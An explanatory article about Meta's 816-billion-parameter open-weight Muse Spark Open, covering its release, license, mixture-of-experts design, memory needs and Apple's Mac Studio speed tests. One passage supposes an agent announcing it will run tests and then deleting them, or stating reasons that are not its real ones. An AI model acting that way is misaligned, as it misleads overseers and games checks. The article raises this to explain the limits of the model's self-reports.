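# Muse Spark Open: Meta's 816-billion-parameter open-weight model

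## What Meta released on 15 October 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

Muse Spark Open is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and other data to produce text and computer code. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released it on 15 October 2026. The model has 816 billion parameters and takes in images, audio and video as well as text. Meta designed it mainly for writing software and carrying out long tasks on a computer. Anyone can download it, unlike most of the strongest American models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them.

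Meta's release post, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), lists four places to get the files. One is Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The others are the model catalogs of three cloud services: Amazon SageMaker AI, Google Cloud Model Garden and Microsoft Foundry Models.

The files are far too big for an ordinary computer, so most users will go through a company that runs the model for them. Meta names seven platforms that offered it from the first day: Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, OpenRouter and Together AI. (A shorter list at the foot of the same post leaves out Groq and Nebius.) They offer the model through an API, a connection over which a customer's program sends requests and gets answers. OpenRouter, unlike the others, passes requests on to other companies' servers.

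### Weights, tokens and training

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and, with enough hardware, train it further to change its behavior. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, which take up 816 gigabytes at one byte each. It uses only 42 billion of them to process any one piece of text because it is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each piece through a few of many parallel sub-networks.

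Those pieces are tokens, the units of text, often parts of words, that a model takes in and produces. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account at once, counting the instructions, any documents and the model's own earlier output. Muse Spark Open's limit is one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. At roughly ten tokens per line, that is 100,000 lines of code, or a thousand files of 100 lines each. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by the Meta team that works on the PyTorch programming library, says the window has room for an entire software project with thousands of files. That may be true for small projects, but many commercial projects have more than 100,000 lines.

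Developers usually train a model in two broad stages. They first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. A base model holds a great deal of information but is awkward to use, because it may well continue a question with more questions. The second stage, post-training, turns it into a product. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and have it attempt tasks, reinforcing whatever scored well. The model also learns most of its habits of refusing dangerous requests at this stage.

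*Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that Meta made Muse Spark Open by giving extra safety post-training to Muse Spark 1.2, a closed model it had released in August. According to PyTorch, Muse Spark Open shares its base model with the newer Muse Spark 1.3. This caused some confusion, and many observers suspected that Meta had taken a better model and damaged it during safety training. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, thought a safety-tuned 1.2 was much more likely (*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026), and the title of the PyTorch post supports his view.

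Meta has published one piece of evidence on how much the base model matters, in *Muse Wonder* (2026). It ran Muse Spark 1.3 and a larger closed model, Muse Wonder Full, at several levels of reasoning effort, which is roughly how much work a model does before it answers. For each level, Meta plotted the score on kinds of task that post-training had targeted against the score on kinds that it had not. Both models did better on the untargeted tasks as effort rose, but at a given score on the targeted tasks, Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones than the trend for 1.3 would predict. Meta attributes this to the larger, stronger base, though the two models may well differ in other ways. If Meta is right, people who train Muse Spark Open further should expect the gains to carry over to new tasks less well than they would from the same training on Wonder's base.

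An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. To fix a program that crashes, for example, an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs the program, reads any error message and tries again. A harness is the software that passes commands and results between the model and its tools, and Muse Code is Meta's harness for programming. Meta used Muse Spark Open with Muse Code to fix bugs, add features and build the finished app for Ice Cubes, an open-source app for the social network Mastodon. According to PyTorch, Meta also trained the model to browse the web, operate desktop and phone interfaces, and split a job among subagents that each take a part.

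A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In MCP-Atlas, for instance, a model receives requests in plain language and has access to 220 tools on 36 servers. Riley explains that the model has to work out which tools to call and in what order. In Meta's own table, Muse Spark Open came top on MCP-Atlas but behind three Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark, so which model counts as "most capable" depends a good deal on who picks the tests.

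### Open-weight and open source

An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, whatever the license allows and whether or not the training data and code are public. Muse Spark Open clearly qualifies. Unsloth, a company that makes tools for training and running such models, has already put a converted copy, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, on Hugging Face. The copy is still labeled with Meta's license, and its file format is for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on people's own machines. Nobody outside Anthropic could make such a copy of Claude, because its weights are not available to download.

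Open source is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that keeps the best-known definition, requires a license to let anyone use the work for any purpose. Muse Glimmer, a smaller Meta model from August, meets that requirement. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard software license, as Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* notes. (In 2024 the Initiative also published a definition for AI systems that asks for the training code and a description of the data, and no license can satisfy that by itself.)

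Even the license of Muse Spark Open falls short of open source. Meta wrote the Muse Model License for this model, and it forbids military use and requires some large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement. Lambert writes that its acceptable use policy alone makes the model "extremely not open-source" by the standards of traditional open-source software. People often confuse "open-weight" with "open source". Meta's own PyTorch team, for example, calls Muse Spark Open "a top open source choice for safety".

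### From Llama to Muse

Meta launched Llama, its earlier family of language models, in February 2023, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). Anyone could download the weights for free, run them on their own equipment and modify them (Fortune, 2026), and many developers built projects on them.

Critics alleged that the training data for Llama 4, the last big Llama release, contained benchmark answers. Fortune reports that Meta later admitted using specialized, unreleased versions of the model to raise some of its scores, while the released version did worse. Meta then reorganized its AI labs. In June 2025 it spent $14.3 billion on a 49 percent stake in the data company Scale AI and made Scale's cofounder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

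The new lab's first model came out the following April with no weights to download. The Decoder, a technology news site, described this as a "sharp break" with what Meta had championed for years. The software engineer Addy Osmani had some sympathy for Meta's position, but wrote that many people felt the closed release as a loss and hoped the company would think again. Over the next six months Meta released the following models:

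- 8 April 2026: Muse Spark (closed). It ran Meta's own assistant, and the only outside access was a private API preview for selected partners. In Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) the company wrote that it hoped to open-source future versions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also mentioned new open-source models that day, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).
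- 9 July 2026: Muse Spark 1.1 (closed). The date comes from Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*. Meta opened its Model API at the same launch, the first time it had sold access to its models, as *Meta Sparks A Price War* records.
- 5 August 2026: Muse Spark 1.2 (closed at first), together with Muse Code. Meta put much more computing power into training on coding tasks and trained the model and the tool together, according to the announcement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes (Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*).
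- 10 August 2026: Muse Glimmer (open). Nolan describes it as a group of models for laptops, and Riley gives the size as 30 billion parameters.
- 2 September 2026: Muse Spark 1.3 (closed). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) agree on the date. Meta held back the highest reasoning setting for more safety testing.
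- 12 October 2026: Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full (closed). Meta offers Wonder through its API and Muse Code, and Wonder Full only to Muse Code subscribers. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) confirms the date.
- 15 October 2026: Muse Spark Open (open-weight).

On the day of the Glimmer launch, Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within the next few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). They took a little over nine weeks to arrive. By then Meta had released two better models: Muse Spark 1.3 had been out for six weeks and Wonder, the best model Meta sells, for three days.

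### Meta's claims for the model

Wang wrote on X that Muse Spark Open "is the most capable US open-weight model to date", as quoted by The Straits Times. That comparison excludes closed American models and the Chinese open-weight models that have led the field for a couple of years. It leaves a short list of rivals, such as Inkling, from the startup Thinking Machines Lab, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Lambert, who has no stake in the release, agrees that Meta's model beats the other American ones "by quite some margin". But he also counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one until Meta's model and Beam, from the American startup Reflection, came out that week. Meta also claims that its model rivals the leading Chinese ones and sometimes outperforms them, which is much more open to dispute.

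Meta calls Muse Spark Open the first model in its class to run on a desktop, by which it means two linked Apple Mac Studio computers with M5 Ultra chips. Each can have up to 512 gigabytes of memory that its graphics cores can use, so the pair has enough to hold the model. Meta does not define "its class", so it is hard to check whether the model is the first. It is easier to check whether the setup is practical, since anyone with two such machines can measure how many tokens per second they produce.

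Meta reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and says the model met the release thresholds in its own rulebook, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It had yet to publish a full evaluation report on release day. Safety is harder to ensure for this model than for a closed one. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut off a customer. It can't do this for a downloaded copy, where the only built-in protection is the model's training, and the person who downloaded it can change that training. Lambert quotes a passage from the model card, the document that accompanies the weights, in which Meta recommends adding further guardrails. A careful business will presumably add them, but an attacker has no reason to.

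Meta also calls the model open. It presents the release as part of giving everyone access to the best models, and says that the license has "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". So some developers can't use it for free, and which ones depends on the wording of the license.

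## How the model is built, according to the published technical documents

Muse Spark Open is a transformer, like nearly all large language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward network. Attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "it" can come to reflect the noun "it" stands for. The feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

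### A mixture-of-experts layer, step by step

In a dense model, every token goes through one large feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture of experts has many smaller networks in its place, the experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. In the example in the Vector Institute's *Mixture-of-Experts*, an introduction from a Canadian research institute, a layer has 16 experts and each token goes through two. For a token with vector x, such a layer typically works like this:

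1. The router has a learned vector wᵢ for each expert i. It multiplies x by wᵢ, number by number, and adds up the results to get the expert's score: sᵢ = wᵢ · x.
2. The router keeps the k highest scores. Only those k experts run.
3. The router converts these k scores into weights that add up to one. The usual formula is gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where the sum covers only the chosen experts.
4. Each chosen expert produces an output vector, Eᵢ(x). The layer multiplies each output by its weight and adds them together: y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x).

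The layer then adds y to x and passes the result on.

In a toy example, a layer has four experts, and the router chooses two of them for a token with the vector x = (1, 2). The expert outputs below are made up.

| Expert | Router vector | Score | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.27 | (0, 10) |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.73 | (4, 0) |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | 0 | none | does not run |
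| D | (0.5, −1) | −1.5 | none | does not run |

B and A have the highest scores. Their weights are exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72, each divided by their sum, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. The layer's output is 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 10) = (2.92, 2.70), and the next layer receives (3.92, 4.70). The model doesn't run C and D for this token, but they have to stay in memory because it may well use them for the next one.

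Some designers calculate the weights over all the experts before dropping any, and some use a different formula for the scores. Most also add a correction during training to stop the router from sending nearly all the input to a few experts, which would leave the others with too little training data.

### 256 experts, eight at a time

Each layer of Muse Spark Open has 256 experts, and the router chooses eight of them per token. Owen (2026), in *What Muse Spark Open's 816B size means for developers*, takes these numbers from the launch post by Hugging Face, which worked with the model's files. A blog post by the chip maker NVIDIA (2026) has the same numbers, but only in an AI-generated summary at the top. Each token therefore uses one in 32 of a layer's experts, compared with one in eight in the Vector Institute's example. There are about 410 trillion ways to choose eight experts from 256,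 so two tokens will rarely get exactly the same set unless they are very similar.

Owen compares this to a hospital with 256 specialists where each patient sees eight. Visits are short, but the hospital has to pay all 256. Owen also points out that, unlike the doctors, the experts don't specialize in subjects such as Python or medicine. Each expert learns whatever patterns training happened to push towards it, and these often make little sense to people. The router also makes a new choice for every token in every layer, so even a short answer uses a large part of the model. If the router chose at random, 100 tokens would use about 96 percent of the experts in each layer.

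The experts hold about 97 percent of the model's parameters, according to Owen. That doesn't quite match Meta's figure of 42 billion active parameters. At 97 percent, the experts would hold 792 billion of the 816 billion parameters, and each token would use one in 32 of those, or about 25 billion. Adding the other 24 billion, which every token uses in attention and elsewhere, gives 49 billion active parameters. The experts would have to hold nearly 98 percent for the total to be 42 billion. Some of the gap is probably rounding, and Meta may also leave some parts out of its count, such as the network that processes images. The gap doesn't matter much in practice, because more than half of the active parameters are in the experts on either count.

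Meta's launch post doesn't give the number of layers, the type of attention or the router's exact formula. The downloadable model includes all three, since no program could run it without them. Muse Glimmer, the smaller model from August, has the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and image encoder design, but it is a poor guide to these details. *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, by Raschka, describes a dense model with a context window of 131,000 tokens and hybrid attention, which usually means that some layers use only recent tokens. Meta may have used hybrid attention in Muse Spark Open too, but it could just as easily have chosen something else for a model with 27 times as many parameters.

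### The computation for one token

The model uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters, or about 5 percent, for each token. Each active parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token takes about 84 billion operations. A dense model of the same size would take 1.6 trillion, or 19 times as many.

This matters a lot to anyone who wants to sell access to the model. NVIDIA says each of its GB300 chips can produce "up to" 50,000 tokens per second across all the users it serves at once. That is surely a best case, since NVIDIA sells the chips. At 84 billion operations per token, that speed takes 4.2 quadrillion operations per second. A dense model of the same size would need 82 quadrillion, far more than the about 15 quadrillion a GB300 can do even in its fastest four-bit mode.

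This reduces only the amount of computation. The computer still has to hold all 816 billion parameters in memory, so the model needs a server or two very large desktops.

### What a million tokens cost in memory

Attention compares each new token with the earlier ones. To avoid processing the earlier tokens again each time, the software stores two sets of numbers for each of them in each layer, called keys and values, in a KV cache. It uses the keys to work out how relevant an earlier token is to the new one, and the values hold the information that the earlier token passes on.

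In Muse Spark Open, the cache takes up about 250 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per number, according to the Hugging Face estimate that Owen reports. A 100-line source file, or about 1,000 tokens, takes up around 4 kilobytes on disk but 250 megabytes in the cache. A full window of a million tokens takes up 266 gigabytes. Each conversation needs its own cache, so serving ten users with full windows would take 2.7 terabytes for the caches alone, which is more than the weights take up even at 16 bits each. NVIDIA gives this as one reason to run the four-bit version of the weights, which leaves more room for long conversations.

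The size of the cache also allows a guess at the number of layers. Many models store eight keys and eight values per token in each layer, each 128 numbers long, which takes 4,096 bytes. Sixty-two such layers would take 254 kilobytes per token, or 266 gigabytes for a window of 1,048,576 tokens (the power of two that programmers often mean by "a million"). But 31 layers with twice as many keys and values would fit the figure equally well, as would a larger number of layers if only some kept the whole cache.

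Long contexts also require computation that the figure of 84 billion operations leaves out. A full cache of 266 gigabytes contains 133 billion numbers. If attention uses each of them for at least one multiplication and one addition, a new token at the end of a full window requires at least 266 billion operations on top of the 84 billion. Some designs avoid part of this by skipping most of the cache. In a design that doesn't, attention starts to account for most of the operations somewhere before 320,000 tokens, and each new token requires several times as much computation after a very long prompt as after a short one.

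For this reason, few people will want to fill the window unless they need to. NVIDIA says the model uses context compaction in long sessions, which generally means replacing older parts of the history with a summary. Reducing a debugging session of 200,000 tokens to a summary of 5,000 would free almost 49 gigabytes. However, the summary may omit a detail that matters later. An agent can reopen a file to recover the detail, but only if it detects that something is missing.

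### Inputs and outputs

A single request can mix text, images, audio and video in any order. A perception encoder with 1.8 billion parameters converts images, video frames and sound into vectors that the main model can process alongside text vectors. NVIDIA describes it as a single encoder with no separate pipelines, while Owen describes an image encoder like Glimmer's and a new audio encoder. Both may well be describing the same 1.8 billion parameters.

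Audio uses 12.5 tokens per second, so an hour of speech takes 45,000 tokens. The context window could hold about 22 hours of audio if it held nothing else. Video fills the window faster because both the frames and the soundtrack use tokens.

The types of input users can send depend on the service or program they use. OpenRouter's *Muse Spark 1.2*, a page for customers of the closed model, lists text, images, video and PDF documents as inputs, but no separate audio. Unsloth has put its converted copy of Muse Spark Open in Hugging Face's category for models that take images and text. That may just be the closest category available, but someone who needs sound should test audio input before downloading hundreds of gigabytes.

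The model outputs only text, including computer code and commands for tools. Meta's product page, *Muse Spark 1.3*, lists separate models for other media, including Muse Image and Muse Voice Transcribe. With the right tools, Muse Spark Open can still edit images and video. In one of Meta's tests, it looked through footage frame by frame in DaVinci Resolve, a video editing program, picked out the strongest moments, and instructed the program to crop them for vertical screens and produce the new video.

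The model always writes out its reasoning before it answers. Users can set the reasoning effort to low, medium, high or xhigh, but they can't turn reasoning off. Owen notes that xhigh appears to be the default in Hugging Face's example code. Each reasoning token takes as much computation as a token of the answer. If the model reasons for 10,000 tokens and then answers in 100, about 99 percent of the output the customer pays for is reasoning, so Owen advises setting the effort to low for simple tasks.

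The model separates reasoning, tool commands and answers with a format called Harmony, which OpenAI introduced with its open-weight gpt-oss models. The model labels each piece of output with a channel, and the label determines whether the harness shows the text to the user, passes it to a tool or hides it. If a harness handles the channels wrongly, tool commands can come out garbled even though the model works fine, so people who compare the model on different services should rule this out before blaming the weights.

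### Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training

Strong evidence suggests that Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, though all of it comes from Meta. Besides the title of the PyTorch post, Meta's launch post contains a small clue. Its text gives no version number, but the file name of its social media preview image starts with "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights".

The shared base with Muse Spark 1.3 is compatible with this, because a developer can post-train one base in several ways. In that case, 1.2, 1.3 and Muse Spark Open all have the same base and differ in their post-training. Meta hasn't said whether it made 1.3 by continuing from 1.2 or by starting again from the base.

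Muse Spark 1.3 is closed, but outsiders can now be fairly confident that it also has about 816 billion parameters, since post-training doesn't normally change a model's size. Scores for 1.3 are weak evidence of how well Muse Spark Open performs. Scores for 1.2 are better evidence, but they predate the safety training, which can make a model slightly worse at other things.

The shared base also helps developers who want to improve the open model. Whatever makes 1.3 better than 1.2 came from post-training, so in principle they could close the gap with their own post-training. They would need a lot of good tasks and computing power, and they would have to start from a finished model. Hugging Face lists two checkpoints, or saved versions of the weights, one at 16 bits and one at four. Neither appears to be the base model, so anyone who dislikes a habit that Meta trained into the model has to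 train it out.

### Training the model to act as an agent

Meta describes the agent training only in general terms. In the August announcement that Willison quotes, the company says it gave Muse Spark 1.2 more diverse training environments. A training environment is a simulated setting with a way to score the result, such as a copy of a software project with a bug and tests that pass once the bug is fixed. Variety matters because a model trained in only a few environments may learn tricks that don't work elsewhere.

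PyTorch says the training used "real developer workflows", such as multi-file changes, debugging sessions and other long tasks. It doesn't say whose workflows these were or how many were used. It also claims "higher first-attempt accuracy" without giving a baseline. NVIDIA uses the same phrase in a nearly identical sentence, so both probably drew on the same marketing text, and NVIDIA's post shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

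One skill the two posts name is splitting a job among subagents, which are copies of the model with their own instructions. This helps with the memory problem because each subagent has its own context window. Four subagents could each read 100,000 tokens of code and send back a page of findings, and the main agent would have to store only four pages. This works well for tasks with independent parts, like searching four parts of a project for the same mistake, but much less well when each step depends on the one before.

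Another skill is computer use, where the model looks at a screen and responds with clicks and keystrokes. PyTorch calls this "unified across desktop, mobile, and browser", which presumably means that one model handles all three. Meta also trained it on long tasks that involve several websites. An example would be booking a trip by finding a date on one site and a hotel on another while keeping track of the budget. NVIDIA adds that the model uses "goal conditioning" to stay on task over a long session. The term usually means that the model receives the goal as part of its input and learns to choose actions that fit it.

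Meta also trained the model to write a short comment on what it is about to do. According to PyTorch, this means "you can always know what it's doing and why". That claim is too strong, because the comment is more text from the same model and nothing in the design forces the next action to match it. A model could write that it is going to run the tests and then delete them. Even when the comment and the action match, the stated reason may not be the real one. The comments are still useful because a person can read them much faster than raw commands, and a program can compare them with the agent's actions and raise an alarm if they differ. But a user who wants to prevent damage should limit the agent's permissions rather than rely on its comments.

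### Fine-tuning with TorchTitan

TorchTitan is PyTorch's software for training large models on many chips. On release day, PyTorch added a definition of Muse Spark Open to it, so developers don't have to code the model's structure themselves. TorchTitan supports both usual kinds of post-training, supervised fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning from scored attempts. The examples can be whole multi-turn conversations, which suits agents because most of an agent's actions respond to the result of its last step.

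Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight and needs far more memory than running the model. A common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the weight and the extra values that the training software stores for it. For 816 billion parameters, that is 13 terabytes. TorchTitan also supports LoRA, which needs less memory because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, which has 16.8 million numbers, a typical LoRA addition consists of two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, with 131,000 numbers in total. That is less than 1 percent as many numbers to train, though the computer still has to hold the full model in memory.

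The mixture-of-experts design makes fine-tuning harder in one respect. Each expert processes only one token in 32 on average, or about 31,000 out of a million tokens of examples. Some will process far fewer, because a narrow set of examples tends to go to the same experts. Developers with little data may therefore do better to train only the attention layers, which process every token.

### Why a kernel can be four times faster and the model only 3 percent

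A GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, carries out each operation with a small program called a kernel. Programmers often write the fastest kernels in a language such as NVIDIA's CUDA, which works only on one manufacturer's chips. Helion is a newer language that lets them write a kernel once and use it on chips from several manufacturers. An automatic tuner then tries many versions of the kernel and keeps the fastest one for the chip being used. Helion has belonged to the PyTorch Foundation, a nonprofit, since April 2026.

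The PyTorch team wrote Helion kernels for Muse Spark Open and compared them on a GB300 with kernels written in NVIDIA's own languages. The Helion kernels were between 1.03 and 3.95 times faster. The same code also ran on AMD's MI350, where the team reports similar gains per kernel, but the model as a whole became only 3 percent faster.

These figures differ so much because the new kernels do only a small part of the work. The operations PyTorch names are RoPE, which marks each token's position, RMSNorm, which rescales vectors to keep their numbers in a manageable range, and quantization, which converts numbers to fewer bits. A model like this usually spends most of its time multiplying vectors by the expert and attention weights, reading those weights from memory and moving data between chips.

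By Amdahl's law, if operations that take up a share p of the running time become s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / (1 − p + p/s) times faster. If every new kernel is 3.95 times faster and the total gain is 3 percent, p is about 4 percent. Even kernels that took no time at all would then speed up the model by only 4 percent. PyTorch doesn't report how many kernels were near the top of the range and how many near the bottom, so the real share could be higher. If the kernels were twice as fast on average, it would be about 6 percent.

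A three percent gain still matters to a company that runs the model on thousands of chips. If it spends $100 million a year on them, it can do the same work for about $97 million. Meta gives no overall figure for NVIDIA's chips, where the gain could be smaller because the older kernels may already have been better.

The PyTorch team has also written what it calls megakernels for SGLang, a program that many companies use to run models. A megakernel combines several operations into one kernel, so the chip doesn't have to start a new kernel for each operation and write the results to memory in between. This helps most when a server has few requests to process at once, because the fixed time needed to start each kernel is then a large part of the total. A single user waiting for an agent to finish may therefore benefit more than a busy data center.

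## Measured speed on linked Mac Studios

Memory is the main obstacle to running Muse Spark Open on desktop computers. All 816 billion parameters have to fit in memory, and at 16 bits each they take up 1.6 terabytes, more than three times what the largest Mac has. To run the model on Macs, people have to store the parameters in fewer bits and split them between machines.

### Fitting the weights into memory

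Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it. Apple tested the model in NVFP4, a four-bit format from NVIDIA. The only values it can store are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. To cover both large and small weights, each block of 16 weights has its own scaling factor. If a block's factor is 0.05, a weight of 0.30 can be stored exactly, as 6 × 0.05. A weight of 0.12 would need the value 2.4, so the software rounds that to 2, which gives 0.10.

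The scaling factor takes eight bits, or half a bit for each weight in the block. At 4.5 bits per weight, 816 billion weights take up 459 gigabytes. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) gives about 493 gigabytes, probably because some parts of the model stay at 16 bits, since rounding does more harm there. A volunteer's four-bit version of Inkling, the Thinking Machines model, stores only the experts that the router chooses from in four bits, according to Hugging Face's *Inkling NVFP4 mlx*. Owen's figures put about 3 percent of Muse Spark Open's parameters outside the experts. If those stayed at 16 bits, the total would be about 494 gigabytes.

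A Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes would have only 19 gigabytes left for the operating system, the KV cache and intermediate results. The cache for a 65,000-token conversation would take up 16 gigabytes, so Apple says that the model doesn't fit on one machine. Two machines have about 530 gigabytes to spare, enough for the cache of a full million-token window.

Macs suit this job because their processor and graphics cores share one pool of memory, called unified memory. In most desktop PCs, the graphics card has its own, much smaller memory. An NVIDIA RTX 5090, one of the best cards for home use, has 32 gigabytes, so it would take 16 of them to hold the four-bit weights. The 5090 reads its memory faster, as Viticci (2026) notes in *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review* after using both, but that doesn't help with a model too big to fit on the card.

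### Two ways to split the model

The simpler way is pipeline parallelism. The first Mac holds the first half of the layers and the second holds the rest. For each new token, the first Mac runs its layers and sends the resulting vector to the second, which runs the remaining layers. This needs little new code and only one transfer per token in that direction. But the model can't start on the next token until it has produced the current one, so with a single user, one machine is always idle. Two machines therefore generate text about as fast as one machine with enough memory would.

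Tensor parallelism splits every layer instead, so all the machines work on the same token at once. Suppose a layer has to multiply the weights (2, 1, 3, 1) by the inputs (1, 4, 2, 5) and add up the results. The first Mac does the first two multiplications and gets 2 + 4 = 6. The second does the other two and gets 6 + 5 = 11. They exchange these partial sums and add them, so both have the answer, 17. Each Mac reads only half of the weights, which saves time, but the Macs have to exchange results in every layer, usually twice.

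The exchanges are small. A vector of 8,000 numbers at 16 bits is 16 kilobytes, which a Thunderbolt 5 cable can carry in about two microseconds at its usual top speed of 10 gigabytes per second. The delay before each transfer starts is the bigger problem, because a 60-layer model would need about 120 exchanges per token. Apple reduces this delay with RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one machine write directly to another's memory without the usual network software. Apple's open-source library JACCL uses RDMA to send data between machines and combine their results.

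Meta's claim that the two Macs "behave like one supercomputer with a terabyte of unified memory" is accurate for capacity but not for speed. Each chip can read its own memory at 1.2 terabytes per second, about 120 times as fast as the cable can transfer data between the Macs.

### Apple's results

Apple published its test on 15 October, the day of the release. It linked Mac Studios with M5 Ultra chips over Thunderbolt 5 and ran the model in a new version of MLX, its open-source framework for machine learning. The benchmark program processed a prompt of 8,192 tokens, generated 128 more and handled one request at a time. With tensor parallelism, two machines produced 24.99 tokens per second and four produced 36.73.

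Apple points out that 36 tokens per second is well above average reading speed. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 27 words per second, and most people read about four. Two machines are also much faster than a reader. However, if the model reasons for 10,000 tokens first, the user waits almost seven minutes for the answer to start with two machines, and four and a half minutes with four. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens in a session would take 67 minutes on two machines, plus the time to read files and run tests.

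The test also generated only 128 tokens, which takes two machines about five seconds, so it can't show whether they keep up that speed for hours, when they are hot and other programs need memory too.

### Why the machines fall short of their theoretical speed

A model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt, a stage Willison describes as limited by computing power. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the active weights and the KV cache from memory. The chip does little arithmetic between reads, so the speed of this stage depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read from memory.

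At 4.5 bits each, the 42 billion active parameters take up about 24 gigabytes, which one M5 Ultra could read 50 times per second. If the machines shared the work perfectly, the ceiling would be 100 reads per second for two and 200 for four. Apple's machines reached only 25 percent of that ceiling with two linked and 18 percent with four.

But 24 gigabytes is probably too low. The file size suggests that attention and the other parts outside the experts stay at 16 bits. Meta's count of 42 billion active parameters implies about 25 billion in the chosen experts and 17 billion elsewhere. The chip would then have to read 14 gigabytes for the experts and 34 for the rest, or 48 in total.

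| Tokens per second | Two machines | Four machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at 24 gigabytes per token | 100 | 200 |
| Ceiling at 48 gigabytes per token | 50 | 100 |
| Measured by Apple | 24.99 | 36.73 |

Under the second assumption, two machines reach half the speed their memory allows, which is much less surprising. The cache makes little difference because it adds only about 2 gigabytes per token after a prompt of this length.

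The rest of the shortfall comes from work that more bandwidth doesn't speed up. The machines have to exchange results, start each kernel, run the router and carry out many small operations. This work takes up a larger share of the time in mixtures of experts, because they read so little from memory for each token. The review site Tom's Hardware found the same thing on single machines when it ran a small mixture-of-experts model, Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B. An Apple M4 Max was only 25 percent faster than two rival systems with half its memory bandwidth.

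Apple's two results allow a rough estimate of how much of the work the machines can share. Suppose each token takes a fixed time a, plus a time b that n machines can divide between them, so that the total is a + b/n. A speed of 24.99 tokens per second means 40.0 milliseconds per token, and 36.73 means 27.2. So:

- a + b/2 = 40.0
- a + b/4 = 27.2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives b/4 = 12.8, so b is 51.2 milliseconds and a is 14.4. The fixed part, a, is about a third of the total with two machines and more than half with four, which is why doubling the machines made the model only 47 percent faster.

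By the same formula, eight machines would generate 48 tokens per second, and no number of machines would exceed 69. The real limit may well be lower, since a larger group has more results to exchange. Two measurements can't test a formula with two unknowns, but the value of b, 51 milliseconds, is at least plausible. An M5 Ultra can read 61 gigabytes in that time, which fits a chip that reads about 50 gigabytes per token at slightly below its top speed much better than one that reads 24 gigabytes.

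### Long prompts

Coding agents often work with far more than 8,192 tokens, so Apple also ran its tests at 65,536 tokens, a sixteenth of Muse Spark Open's context window.

A longer prompt mainly lengthens the wait for the first token. On the two smaller models that Apple ran on a single machine, Qwen 3.8 and Mistral Medium 3.5, the M5 Ultra reached the first token up to 4.6 times as fast as the older M3 Ultra because it has new hardware for multiplying matrices. Linking machines also shortens the wait. Voorhees (2026), in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model*, reports a speedup of up to 1.8 times for very large contexts, and KMUG's *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026), a Korean report on Apple's test, says the wait was considerably shorter with four machines than with two.

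It is possible to work out the shortest wait that the hardware would allow. Willison quotes a figure of 26 trillion operations per second for the M3 Ultra. If the M5 Ultra is at best 4.6 times as fast, it can do about 120 trillion, and two of them can do 240 trillion. Muse Spark Open needs 84 billion operations per token before attention, so the shortest possible waits on two machines are:

- 3 seconds for 8,192 tokens
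- 23 seconds for 65,536 tokens
- 6 minutes for a full window, which attention could more than double.

Real waits will be longer, because programs rarely use a chip's full computing power. But an agent doesn't have to wait this long at every step. If the software keeps the KV cache, the model only has to process new text, such as an error message or the next file.

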